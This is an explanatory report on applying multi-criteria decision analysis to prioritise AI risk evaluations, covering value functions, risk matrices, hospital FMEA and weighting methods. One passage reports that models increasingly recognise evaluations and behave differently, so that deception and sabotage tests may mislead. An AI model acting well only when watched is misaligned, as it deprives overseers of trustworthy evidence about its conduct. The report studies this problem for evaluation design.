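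Preferential independence is harder to achieve. Marsh and colleagues give the example of how often patients take a drug and how they take it. An extra injection a day is a bigger nuisance than an extra pill, so nobody can value the frequency without knowing the method. A practical warning sign, according to the Government Analysis Function's guide, is that someone asked for a preference on one criterion answers that "it depends" on another.

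An AI evaluator can probably treat staff time and disruption to the developer as independent, because saving a month of work is worth about the same whether or not the test interrupts the developer's service. Severity and likelihood are not independent, because the importance of a 10 percentage point increase in a harm's likelihood depends on how severe the harm is.

The team could multiply severity by probability to get a single criterion, expected harm. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) warns that this can put an extreme but improbable harm in the lowest risk class. A regulator could instead first apply a threshold to severity, then allocate resources accordingly. The two methods would classify different AI systems as high-risk, so the team would have to make a value judgment just to settle its criteria.

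### Risks or evaluations as the options

Most published efforts to set AI priorities rank risks, as Saeri and colleagues did. An evaluator could build tests for the risks at the top of such a ranking.

Lawmakers and developers can use a ranking of risks by harm to plan rules and safeguards as well as tests. Experts can estimate harm without guessing about tests that nobody has designed. The ranking also makes it harder for a team to drift toward whatever is easiest to measure, a tendency that may be one reason there are so many benchmark questions about hallucination.

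But the team is choosing which tests to build, and a grave risk may have no valid test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated and behave differently than in real use. This is a particular problem for tests of deception and sabotage, because a model that intended harm would have reason to behave well during them. A team could spend a year on such a test and get a reassuring but meaningless result. A lesser risk, such as sycophancy, might have a cheap test that determines whether a model is ready for release.

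A single risk can also have several possible tests, and a ranking of risks by name would not distinguish between them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes each evaluation as a combination of a risk and a method. Two of its examples concern biological weapons. In one, evaluators with deep access to a model try to extract detailed instructions for advanced weapons, which could require classified information. In the other, they study how much a model helps people who use only unclassified information. The memo recommends that government bodies develop the first kind themselves and fund outside organizations to develop the second.

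The options should therefore be evaluations, each defined by a risk and a method. A team could still drift toward easy tests, but severity remains one of the criteria, and the team can add research on measuring a neglected risk as a separate option. It should also publish a list of the serious risks it ranked low for lack of a valid test, because readers might otherwise assume that those risks are less dangerous.

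### Comparing three cyber tests

When the options being compared are evaluations, some criteria have to describe the quality of the test. Mougan and colleagues take their criteria from the EU principle of proportionality, which requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. The paper lists four properties to consider, all of them matters of degree:

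- *Realistic*: it reflects real conditions, including incomplete information and human behavior.
- *Sensitive*: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- *Specific*: it tests capabilities that matter for the risk in question.
- *Rigorous*: it follows good measurement practice, including checks of validity and reliability.

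A suitable evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the test and any intrusion on the developer, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its value, given how risky the model appears to be and how much the developer can afford.

Mougan and colleagues apply these ideas to the risk that an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest of the three tests they compare, but it gives the model strong hints that real attackers don't get, including the sections of code that contain deliberately planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more of the attack process, but evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym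 appears to be the most expensive, but its larger and more varied set of flaws makes its results more sensitive, specific and statistically reliable.

All three methods are arguably suitable. Each can also be necessary, because it can provide a level of information that neither of the others can match at a lower burden. In MCDA terms, suitability is a screen and necessity is a dominance check, which removes any option that is no better than another on any criterion and worse on at least one. Neither step removes any of the three methods.

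Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could balance information against burden by using the tests in sequence. It might begin with HonestCyberEval, because a model that fails even with strong hints is unlikely to succeed without them. Success would be only weak evidence of danger, so the regulator could then require BountyBench or CyberGym. An MCDA that treated the three tests as alternatives and chose the one with the highest score might select CyberGym for every model, including weak ones that the less burdensome HonestCyberEval would have ruled out.

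The comparison is qualitative, with no figures for information or burden, and it describes existing tests. A team planning a new test can only predict how realistic or sensitive it will be. The feasibility criterion in the tree is a rough prediction of how likely the team is to produce a test that is good enough on all four properties.

### Who can build the test

Thurnherr and colleagues propose criteria for deciding whether a government body, an AI company or an independent organization should develop a given evaluation. They mention nine criteria in their abstract but number only eight in the text. Four depend on the risk: the subject expertise required, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the evaluation, and how strongly a developer's incentives favor preventing the harm. The other four depend on the method: the model access required, the cost of development, the technical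 expertise required, and how easily an outsider can verify the finished test. They use such criteria to identify who is capable of developing the evaluation, then who among them is most suitable.

Some of these criteria can help decide which evaluation should come first, though they do not settle the order. Expertise, security clearance and access can rule out evaluations that a team cannot build. A university group without clearance, for example, cannot build a test that depends on classified weapons data, however serious the risk. Incentives may also affect priorities. If companies have a commercial reason to avoid a certain test, an independent evaluator has more reason to build it, because otherwise it may never be built.

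Together, these sources suggest a long list of candidate criteria:

| Criteria about the risk | Criteria about the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | Gap in existing tests |
| Likelihood of the harm | Realism, sensitivity, specificity and rigor |
| Number of people affected | Burden on the developer |
| Speed of spread | Expertise, clearance and access required |
| Time left to intervene | Ease of outside verification |
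| Duration and reversibility | Upkeep and expected useful life |

No team should use all the criteria in the table, because several overlap and an evaluation's useful life may be hard to predict when models improve quickly. The table omits cost because the Government Analysis Function recommends keeping it out of the weighted criteria and comparing it with the total benefit afterward.

### An invented example

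Suppose an evaluation team is choosing among four projects, each of which would build an evaluation for a different risk. It scores each project from 0 to 100 on each of the four criteria from the tree, with higher scores always favoring the project. For the gap in existing tests, 0 means the risk is already well tested and 100 means no useful test exists. For feasibility, 0 means nobody knows how to build a valid test.

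| Risk to evaluate | Severity (weight 0.35) | Likelihood (weight 0.25) | Gap in existing tests (weight 0.20) | Feasibility of a valid test (weight 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a misuse risk that is already well tested | 80 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| B: emotional dependence on chatbots | 40 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| C: sabotage of research by a model | 100 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| D: a diffuse political risk with no known valid test | 100 | 70 | 100 | 0 |

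All of these numbers, including the weights, are invented and are not estimates of real risks. The scales are fixed in advance, so the lowest score on a criterion does not have to be 0.

Intuitively, A and D should come last. The team could easily build another test for A, but it would add almost nothing to the existing ones. D is serious and untested, but the team does not know how to build a test that works. The choice between B and C is harder, because B is much more likely and easier to test, while C would be far more severe. The criteria and weights look reasonable at first glance, and later sections test whether they rank the four projects sensibly.

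## Scoring each risk with expert estimates and rating scales

In the invented example, project A scores 80 for severity and project C scores 100. For a few risks, a real team might base such scores on measurements, such as the money people lose to fraud, but for most it would have to ask experts, usually with a rating scale. Either way, it needs a rule for turning the measurements or answers into scores, and a bad rule can produce the wrong ranking even when the measurements and answers are good.

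### Value functions

Decision analysts call this rule a value function. It assigns a number to each possible level of performance on a criterion, based on how much people value it. The apartment renter built one for commuting time.

The renter's steps had to be equal in value because the additive model gives every point on a criterion the same weight. If the ten points from 80 to 90 meant far more harm than the ten from 10 to 20, no single weight could be right for both.

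Suppose a team measures severity by the number of deaths in a plausible bad incident, from 1 to 1 million. With a straight-line value function, 1,000 deaths score 0.1 out of 100 and 100,000 score 10. Because this puts nearly every incident close to zero, the team may decide to give equal points for each tenfold increase instead, so that 1,000 deaths score 50 and 100,000 score 83. This scale is easier to use, but as a value function it implies that going from 1 death to 10 is as bad as going from 100,000 to 1 million, which few people would accept if it were stated explicitly.

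*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain what arithmetic each type permits. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also mean equal differences in the amount. On a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, twice the number also means twice the amount. Adding weighted scores requires at least interval scales, and multiplying scores generally requires ratio scales. A rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal unless someone has checked that its steps are equal.

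### How 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

The Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 is a large-scale example of expert scoring. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds of questions, which ran between September and November 2025. The 24 risk categories they scored, some of which overlap, come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

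Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that a risk might cause in the next five years: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In the second and third rounds, experts saw the panel's earlier answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

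An expert who gives a risk a 10% chance of minor harm, 40% of substantial, 30% of severe and 20% of catastrophic is giving it a mean severity of 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6. These five risks had the highest means across the panel under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
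| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only 0.05 points of mean severity separate first place from fifth, but the probabilities of catastrophe differ much more. Ranked by probability of catastrophe, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems) drops from a tie for first to fourth. The biggest discrepancy is for AI misalignment, which is not in the table. Experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above false information, but it missed the top five for mean severity. A team that built tests for the five risks with the highest mean severity would therefore include false information and leave out misalignment.

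The intervals are wide and overlap, so even the ranking of risks by probability of catastrophe is uncertain. They also reflect only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, and don't account for mistakes the whole field shares.

Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and inequality and power centralization (11% each). Competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Because the mitigations change the order of the risks, a team that uses these estimates has to decide whether to assume the mitigations will happen. The experts were given only a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so they may have had different policies in mind.

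It is hard to tell how far the experts agreed about severity. Saeri and colleagues set a consensus threshold for who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not for severity, because they thought such thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions. They report that most estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial" and that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. They do not report how much the severity estimates changed between rounds. The later questionnaires were pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged.

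### Why overreliance ranked so differently

All the experts could also choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI and so covers project B, ranked eighth in these choices but 20th in mean severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People may have chosen risks outside their expertise because those risks were salient to them. Everyone could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only people with relevant knowledge rated its severity. Experts may also care about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture.

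The second explanation looks plausible because none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers mental health or relationships. The areas are physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy. An expert could count suicides as physical harm, but one who expected chatbots to leave millions of people lonelier would have had no obvious category for that. The 20th place is therefore weak evidence that project B deserves a low severity score. The scale also does not cover the welfare of AI systems, and the researchers recognized this and left that risk out of their main figures.

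### Testing the severity scale

The scale describes each level in all ten areas. The columns for physical harm and financial loss are the easiest to check:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
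| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Level 4 covers about 100 to 1 million deaths, and level 5 covers 1 million deaths to the death of everyone. Together they span nearly eight orders of magnitude, but averaging the ratings gives the step from 4 to 5 the same weight as the step from 1 to 2, which separates minor injuries from more serious ones.

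Two risks with the same mean severity score can differ greatly in expected deaths. In an invented example, the first risk has a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 40% chance of severe harm, and the second has an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. If substantial, severe and catastrophic harm score 3, 4 and 5, both risks have a mean severity of 3.4. But if those levels represent 50, 10,000 and 2 million deaths, the first risk has about 4,000 expected deaths and the second about 400,000.

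The two columns also don't match. The substantial level ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per death. The severe level ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is only $10,000 per death, and the catastrophic level starts at $100,000 per death. For anyone who values a life at $1 million or more, a risk that mostly costs money reaches the top level too easily. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the areas may not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, is on the same level as 1 million deaths but might be closer to 100 million.

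Experts also read the scale differently. One found it hard to imagine only negligible or minor harm from overreliance, because a single court case with AI-invented citations could cost $10,000. Another wrote that AI scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, a figure apparently reached by spreading $100 billion over five years. A third calculated that a year of unemployment for 1 million software engineers would count as catastrophic even if society gained overall. This expert also asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range the scale does not cover.

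The researchers used this scale anyway because they needed a single one for harms as different as deaths and voter suppression, and this was the best one they could find to adapt. Its five levels and written examples gave experts something concrete to judge by without overloading them. After six experts tried a draft and commented on it, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This created the gap, but they judged that a sixth level would burden experts more than it would improve the results.

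They also warn that the probabilities are the beliefs of AI risk specialists without a track record in forecasting. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. According to the paper, the results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a 20% estimate and a 2% forecast would also agree by that standard. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The paper uses 10% only as a reference point and cautions that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

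Asking for a full distribution and publishing the data were still good decisions, because another team can keep the percentages and replace the numbers 1 to 5 with its own values. With values of 0, 1, 5, 30 and 100 units of harm, the two invented risks would no longer tie, as the first would score 15 and the second 24. Using such scores in the severity column of the A-to-D example would count likelihood twice, because the percentages already reflect it and it has its own column.

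### Risk matrices

Many organizations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix. This is a table with categories of frequency along one side, categories of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. According to *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

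The results are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe hazards tend to be rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's example, a matrix with two categories on each side, in which frequency and severity always add up to the same number. Suppose that number is 0.75 and that "high" means anything above 0.5. A hazard that is low on both gets a low rating, and one that is high on just one gets a medium rating:

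| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The matrix ranks the middle hazard last, although its risk is more than twice that of the others. With these numbers, every hazard rated medium carries less risk than every hazard rated low, so a manager would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

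Krisper repeats a more concrete case from Cox. A US military standard would rate a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour as medium and a leak of 10 pounds once a week as high, even though the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the same low category, but it did not put any real infection in a higher category than a larger risk. The researchers found such an error only after adding points from a curve fitted to the real data. The test was not very demanding, however, because the data had no infections in the middle of the frequency range. They recommend keeping risk matrices, but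 only to inform decisions.

Projects B and C fit Cox's pattern because B is more likely and C is more severe. If a team rated both "medium," the ratings would not show which to work on first.

### Risk priority numbers in hospitals

Many hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is also common in the aerospace and car industries. A team maps a process, such as giving a drug, and lists the ways it could go wrong. It rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The team usually starts with the highest-numbered failures.

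In *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology*, staff rated the problem of having only three concentrations of potassium chloride solution to choose from as 9 for frequency, 5 for severity and 9 for detection. They multiplied these ratings to get 405, which was above the cutoff of 300 they had set for problems to deal with first. Studies in *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of care for children and adolescents, used cutoffs of 65, 150 and 212.5, though the study with the cutoff of 65 rated severity only up to 5. NVIDIA's formula for AI risk also multiplies three ratings, with observability in place of detection.

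Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that multiplying the ratings is unsound because they are ordinal. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as scores, and very different failures can have the same score. A failure rated 3, 8 and 8 scores 192, as does one rated 8, 3 and 8. If the team raises the first rating of each by one point, the first score rises by 64 points and the second by only 24.

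The three researchers also tested FMEA with hospital staff. In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in the same English health service trust separately analyzed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. According to *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), one team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The teams also disagreed on the top five failures, so the difference was not just a matter of one team scoring more strictly. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, with nine in common. Two teams are too few to establish how much results usually vary, but in this case a hospital would have spent its money differently depending on which team it asked.

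In the 2012 paper, Shebl and colleagues checked the same teams' work against outside evidence. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped. The researchers then asked 56 staff who had not taken part to comment on the results. Only three replied, and one pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies.

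The hospitals' incident database, a harder test, contained 22 relevant incidents from three years, and the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. In seven of the other nine, patients never received a dose. This was the most common kind of incident in the database, but the teams had not listed it. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. The teams' ratings for severity and probability did not correlate significantly with those in the database.

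Staff do not report every incident, so the teams may have been closer to the truth about frequency than the database suggests. The missing doses are harder to excuse, because no scoring method can prioritize a failure that nobody has listed. The researchers still consider FMEA useful for understanding a process, but advise hospitals not to set safety priorities by its results alone.

### Probabilities, natural units and ranges

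Krisper would replace ordinal ratings with estimates in natural units, such as deaths, dollars or events per year. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to estimate the likelihood of losses of different sizes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that experts think emotional dependence (B) has an 80–100% chance of causing 10 to 1,000 deaths over five years, and sabotage by a model (C) has a 1–10% chance of causing 1,000 to 1 million. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives 8 to 1,000 expected deaths for B and 10 to 100,000 for C. The ranges overlap, so the team cannot be sure which risk is worse, but C could be far worse. If the team recorded only the severity scores of 40 and 100, it would lose both the overlap and the possible size of the gap.

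*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes something similar, based on a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers can often calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts, but nobody can divide an AI model into parts in this way, and new dangers have no history. Under the proposal, assessors therefore choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact figures. They also trace the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. This lets other experts challenge a particular step, which is difficult when assessors record only a score.

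Bands like these also simplify the arithmetic. If each step on both scales stands for a factor of ten, a team can add the steps to get the order of magnitude of the expected harm. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of 10,000 deaths is 10⁻² × 10⁴ = 10², or 100 expected deaths. Multiplying the step numbers, as hospitals do with their ratings, would give a figure with no clear meaning.

None of this helps much if the experts consistently overestimate probabilities. Experts are well calibrated if about 10% of the events to which they give a 10% chance happen. Catastrophes are too rare to check this directly, but a team can ask its experts to forecast results it will know within months, such as whether the next model will pass a particular cybersecurity test. Good short-term forecasts don't guarantee good estimates of catastrophe, but repeated overestimates would be reason to discount an expert's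 other figures. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. A team with enough time could use both, with specialists explaining how a harm might occur and forecasters estimating how likely it is.

Some harms have no natural unit. For project D, the diffuse political risk, a team would still need levels with written descriptions, like those in the Delphi study. It could turn the levels into a usable scale by asking experts how much worse each step up makes the harm, compared with the step before, and giving larger steps more points. If the experts can't answer, the team knows only the order of the levels and should not put the level numbers into a weighted sum.

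## Setting the weights

A weight describes a trade-off between the ranges of two criteria, so it has no meaning without those ranges. The apartment renter gave commuting time the highest weight because one apartment was half an hour closer to work than another. If all three commutes had taken between 28 and 30 minutes, the renter should have given commuting almost no weight, however much they disliked long trips. Likewise, an evaluation team can't say whether severity is "more important" than feasibility until it knows how big a change in each it is comparing.

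### The range error

A team that changes a criterion's scale but keeps its weight changes the trade-off between criteria, often without noticing. In the invented example, project C (a model sabotaging research) leads project B (emotional dependence on chatbots) by 66.5 to 64.5 on the original scales.

Suppose an analyst sees that all the likelihood scores lie between 30 and 90, and stretches the scale so that 30 becomes 0 and 90 becomes 100. Analysts often build scales this way for one-off decisions. Nobody has learned anything new about the risks, but B now leads by 8 points:

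| Likelihood scale | Weight of likelihood | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| Stretched, same weight | 0.25 | 67 | 59 |
| Stretched, corrected weight | 0.15 | 57 | 59 |

The stretched scale covers only 60 of the original 100 points, so the weight must fall to 0.25 × 60/100 = 0.15. This restores C's lead of 2 points. The weights now add up to 0.9 instead of 1, which does not affect the ranking. For any straight-line scale, the corrected weight is the old weight times the new range, divided by the old range.

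### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the method the apartment renter used, participants weight each criterion with the range of its scale in mind. They imagine an option at the bottom of every scale and choose the one scale on which they would most like to move it to the top. They give that move (the "swing") 100 points and rate the other swings against it.

The evaluation team would first agree on what the ends of each scale mean. It would then imagine a project to test for a harm that is trivial, extremely unlikely and already covered by existing tests, and for which nobody could build another valid test. If the team would most want to raise severity from the bottom of its scale to the top, that change gets 100 points. The team might give the same change 70 points for likelihood, and 55 each for the gap in existing tests and for feasibility. Dividing each score by the total of 280 and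 rounding to the nearest 0.05 gives the example's weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20.

The team can check these points against its other preferences. The gap and feasibility have 110 points together, so the team should slightly prefer raising both to raising severity alone. If it doesn't, some of the points are wrong.

Swing weighting is harder than it looks, because participants have to judge options that nobody would propose. They may also reject the question if, for example, they see no point in raising the severity of a harm that has almost no chance of happening. In that case the criteria are not preferentially independent, and no set of weights can fix that.

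### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty devised in the 1970s, breaks the task into smaller judgments. Participants compare the criteria two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). Four criteria require six comparisons, and ten require 45.

Suppose a team rates severity as 3 times as important as likelihood, likelihood as 2 times as important as feasibility, and severity as 5 times as important as feasibility. The first two answers imply that the third should be 3 × 2 = 6, so the team is slightly inconsistent. The analyst puts the ratios in a table and calculates the weights that best represent them, which are about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. (Mathematically, they are the table's principal eigenvector.)

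The analyst then measures the inconsistency:

CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

CR = CI / RI

Here n is the number of criteria, and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. CI is the consistency index, and RI is its average for tables of random answers, about 0.58 for three criteria. CR is the consistency ratio, which by convention should not exceed 0.10. In the example, λ is 3.004 and CR is 0.003. If the team had instead called severity and feasibility equally important, CR would have been 0.32, and the analyst would have asked the team to reconsider.

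Many people fail this check. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026), pairs of law students used AHP on legal questions after a specialist trained them. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

The second ISPOR report notes that people using AHP give weights before anyone has set the ranges of the criteria. A team can pass the consistency check by judging which criteria are important "in general", but its answers may still be meaningless because they don't account for those ranges.

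AHP is also controversial because of rank reversal, in which adding a new option changes the order of the existing ones. Suppose two tests, X and Y, are compared on two equally weighted criteria. Y is four times as good on the first, and X is three times as good on the second. In its original form, AHP divides each criterion's score among the options in these proportions, so Y gets 0.8 and 0.25 and X gets 0.2 and 0.75. Y wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If Z, an exact copy of Y, is added, each criterion's score is divided among three options. X then gets 1/9 and 3/5, Y gets 4/9 and 1/5, and X beats Y by 0.356 to 0.322.

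Critics regard this as a defect because the copy adds no information about X or Y. Defenders reply that an option can lose value when it stops being unique. An evaluator would have little use for both Y and Z, which is a reason to build only one of them, but this doesn't make X any better. A team can avoid the problem by using AHP only to set the weights and scoring the options on fixed scales.

### Discrete choice experiments and point allocation

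In a discrete choice experiment, participants never rate the criteria. They see pairs of complete options and choose one from each pair. One project might address a harm that could kill 10,000 people and has a 5% chance of happening, while the other addresses a harm that could kill 100 people and has a 60% chance. After many such choices, the analyst estimates the weights that best explain them. A common model is

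P = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

where P is the probability that someone chooses the first option, and V₁ and V₂ are the two options' weighted sums. If the sums are equal, P is 50%. If the first is larger by 1, P is 73%. The model allows for some randomness because researchers can't observe everything that affects a choice.

These experiments force people to make trade-offs between stated amounts, so they suit public surveys. But they need many respondents, and there may be too few qualified AI evaluators to take part. Most health care versions use only four or five criteria because people struggle to compare longer descriptions. The design can also affect the result. In conjoint analysis, a closely related method, adding two intermediate levels to a criterion changed its estimated importance about as much as tripling its range.

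Point allocation is much simpler. Participants divide 100 points among the criteria, or rate each criterion separately on a scale such as 1 to 5. This takes minutes and needs no software, but it doesn't require participants to think about ranges. With separate ratings, they can also rate every criterion as important. According to the second ISPOR report, such methods tend to give the criteria similar weights.

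### Weights without ranges in medicine

*The use of MCDA in HTA* (Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues, 2018) reports that half of the health care MCDAs that disclosed a weighting method used one that ignored the ranges. Its main example is a German study that used EVIDEM, a well-known framework for assessing treatments, to evaluate a heart sensor. Stakeholders rated the importance of 14 criteria from 1 to 5 before learning the details of the sensor.

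The average weights ran from 0.057 for the effect on the budget to 0.086 for improved effectiveness. Equal weights would have been 0.071 each. On a scale from 1 to 5, no one can value one criterion more than five times as much as another, and after averaging, the largest weight was only 1.5 times the smallest.

Some of the trade-offs look odd. The type of medical service, which ranges from minor benefits such as symptom relief to major ones such as a cure, had a weight of 0.067, and safety had a weight of 0.070. All else being equal, the stakeholders would therefore prefer a treatment that relieved symptoms and was much safer than its rivals to a less safe one that cured the disease. That might be sensible for a mild disease with a dangerous cure, but the criteria did not specify how severe the disease was or how dangerous the cure. Marsh and colleagues argue that nobody can tell what the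 weights mean, though they do not claim that the weights are wrong.

### Why emerging risks are harder

For a treatment that has finished its trials, analysts can look up the smallest and largest effects before they ask for weights. Marsh and colleagues warn that this is difficult for technologies still in development, because nobody yet knows the range of effects. In their view, analysts can either ask for weights over the whole range of possible performance or give up on a model that works for every decision.

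The severity of emerging AI risks could range from a few injuries to millions of deaths. The second ISPOR report advises against using ranges that go beyond participants' experience, but a team that follows this advice would have to leave out the catastrophes it most wants to prevent.

The range can also change after the team has set its weights. Suppose the severity scale ends at 100,000 deaths and a new model makes 1 million deaths plausible. If every death counts equally, the range becomes ten times as long, and severity's weight must rise from 0.35 to 0.84 to preserve the original trade-offs. If the scale instead gives equal points for each tenfold increase in deaths, the range grows from five steps to six and the weight rises only to 0.39. The team should record the weights together with what the ends of each scale represent, and revise the weights whenever an end changes.

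### Measured biases

People adjust their weights too little when a range changes, even if they are told the ranges. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, they averaged 0.34 on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared direct ratings of importance with trade-off questions and swing weighting. The direct ratings did not respond to the range at all, and even the best result in these experiments was only 0.78 on the same index.

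To correct the range error, the likelihood weight had to fall from 0.25 to 0.15. A team that made only a third of this cut would stop at about 0.22, and B would still lead by almost 5 points. Calculating the correction is therefore safer than asking people for new weights.

In the first set of experiments, weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on the ranges the researchers supplied. This weakens one defense of direct ratings, which is that people already have a plausible range in mind and are right to ignore small changes in the list of options.

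The structure of the criteria also affects their weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied what happens when a criterion is divided into more detailed parts. Early experiments of this kind suggested that the parts together get more weight than the undivided criterion. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that this happens because people start by giving every criterion the same weight and then adjust too little.

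This could change whether B or C wins. Suppose the team's true preferences are the weights in the example, but its members start from equal weights and move only halfway toward their true weights. With four criteria, severity starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.30, and B wins by 66 to 64.5. If someone first splits severity into deaths and economic damage, there are five criteria, and the two parts together start at 0.40 and end at 0.375. If both parts have the same scores that severity had, C wins by 68.25 to 63.25.

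The evidence on splitting is mixed, however. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that splitting a criterion could raise or lower its weight. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, criticize earlier researchers for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend toward equal weights. If half a panel gives severity 0.5 and likelihood 0.1, and the other half does the reverse, the average is 0.3 for each, although no panelist gave either criterion that weight.

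### Equal weights

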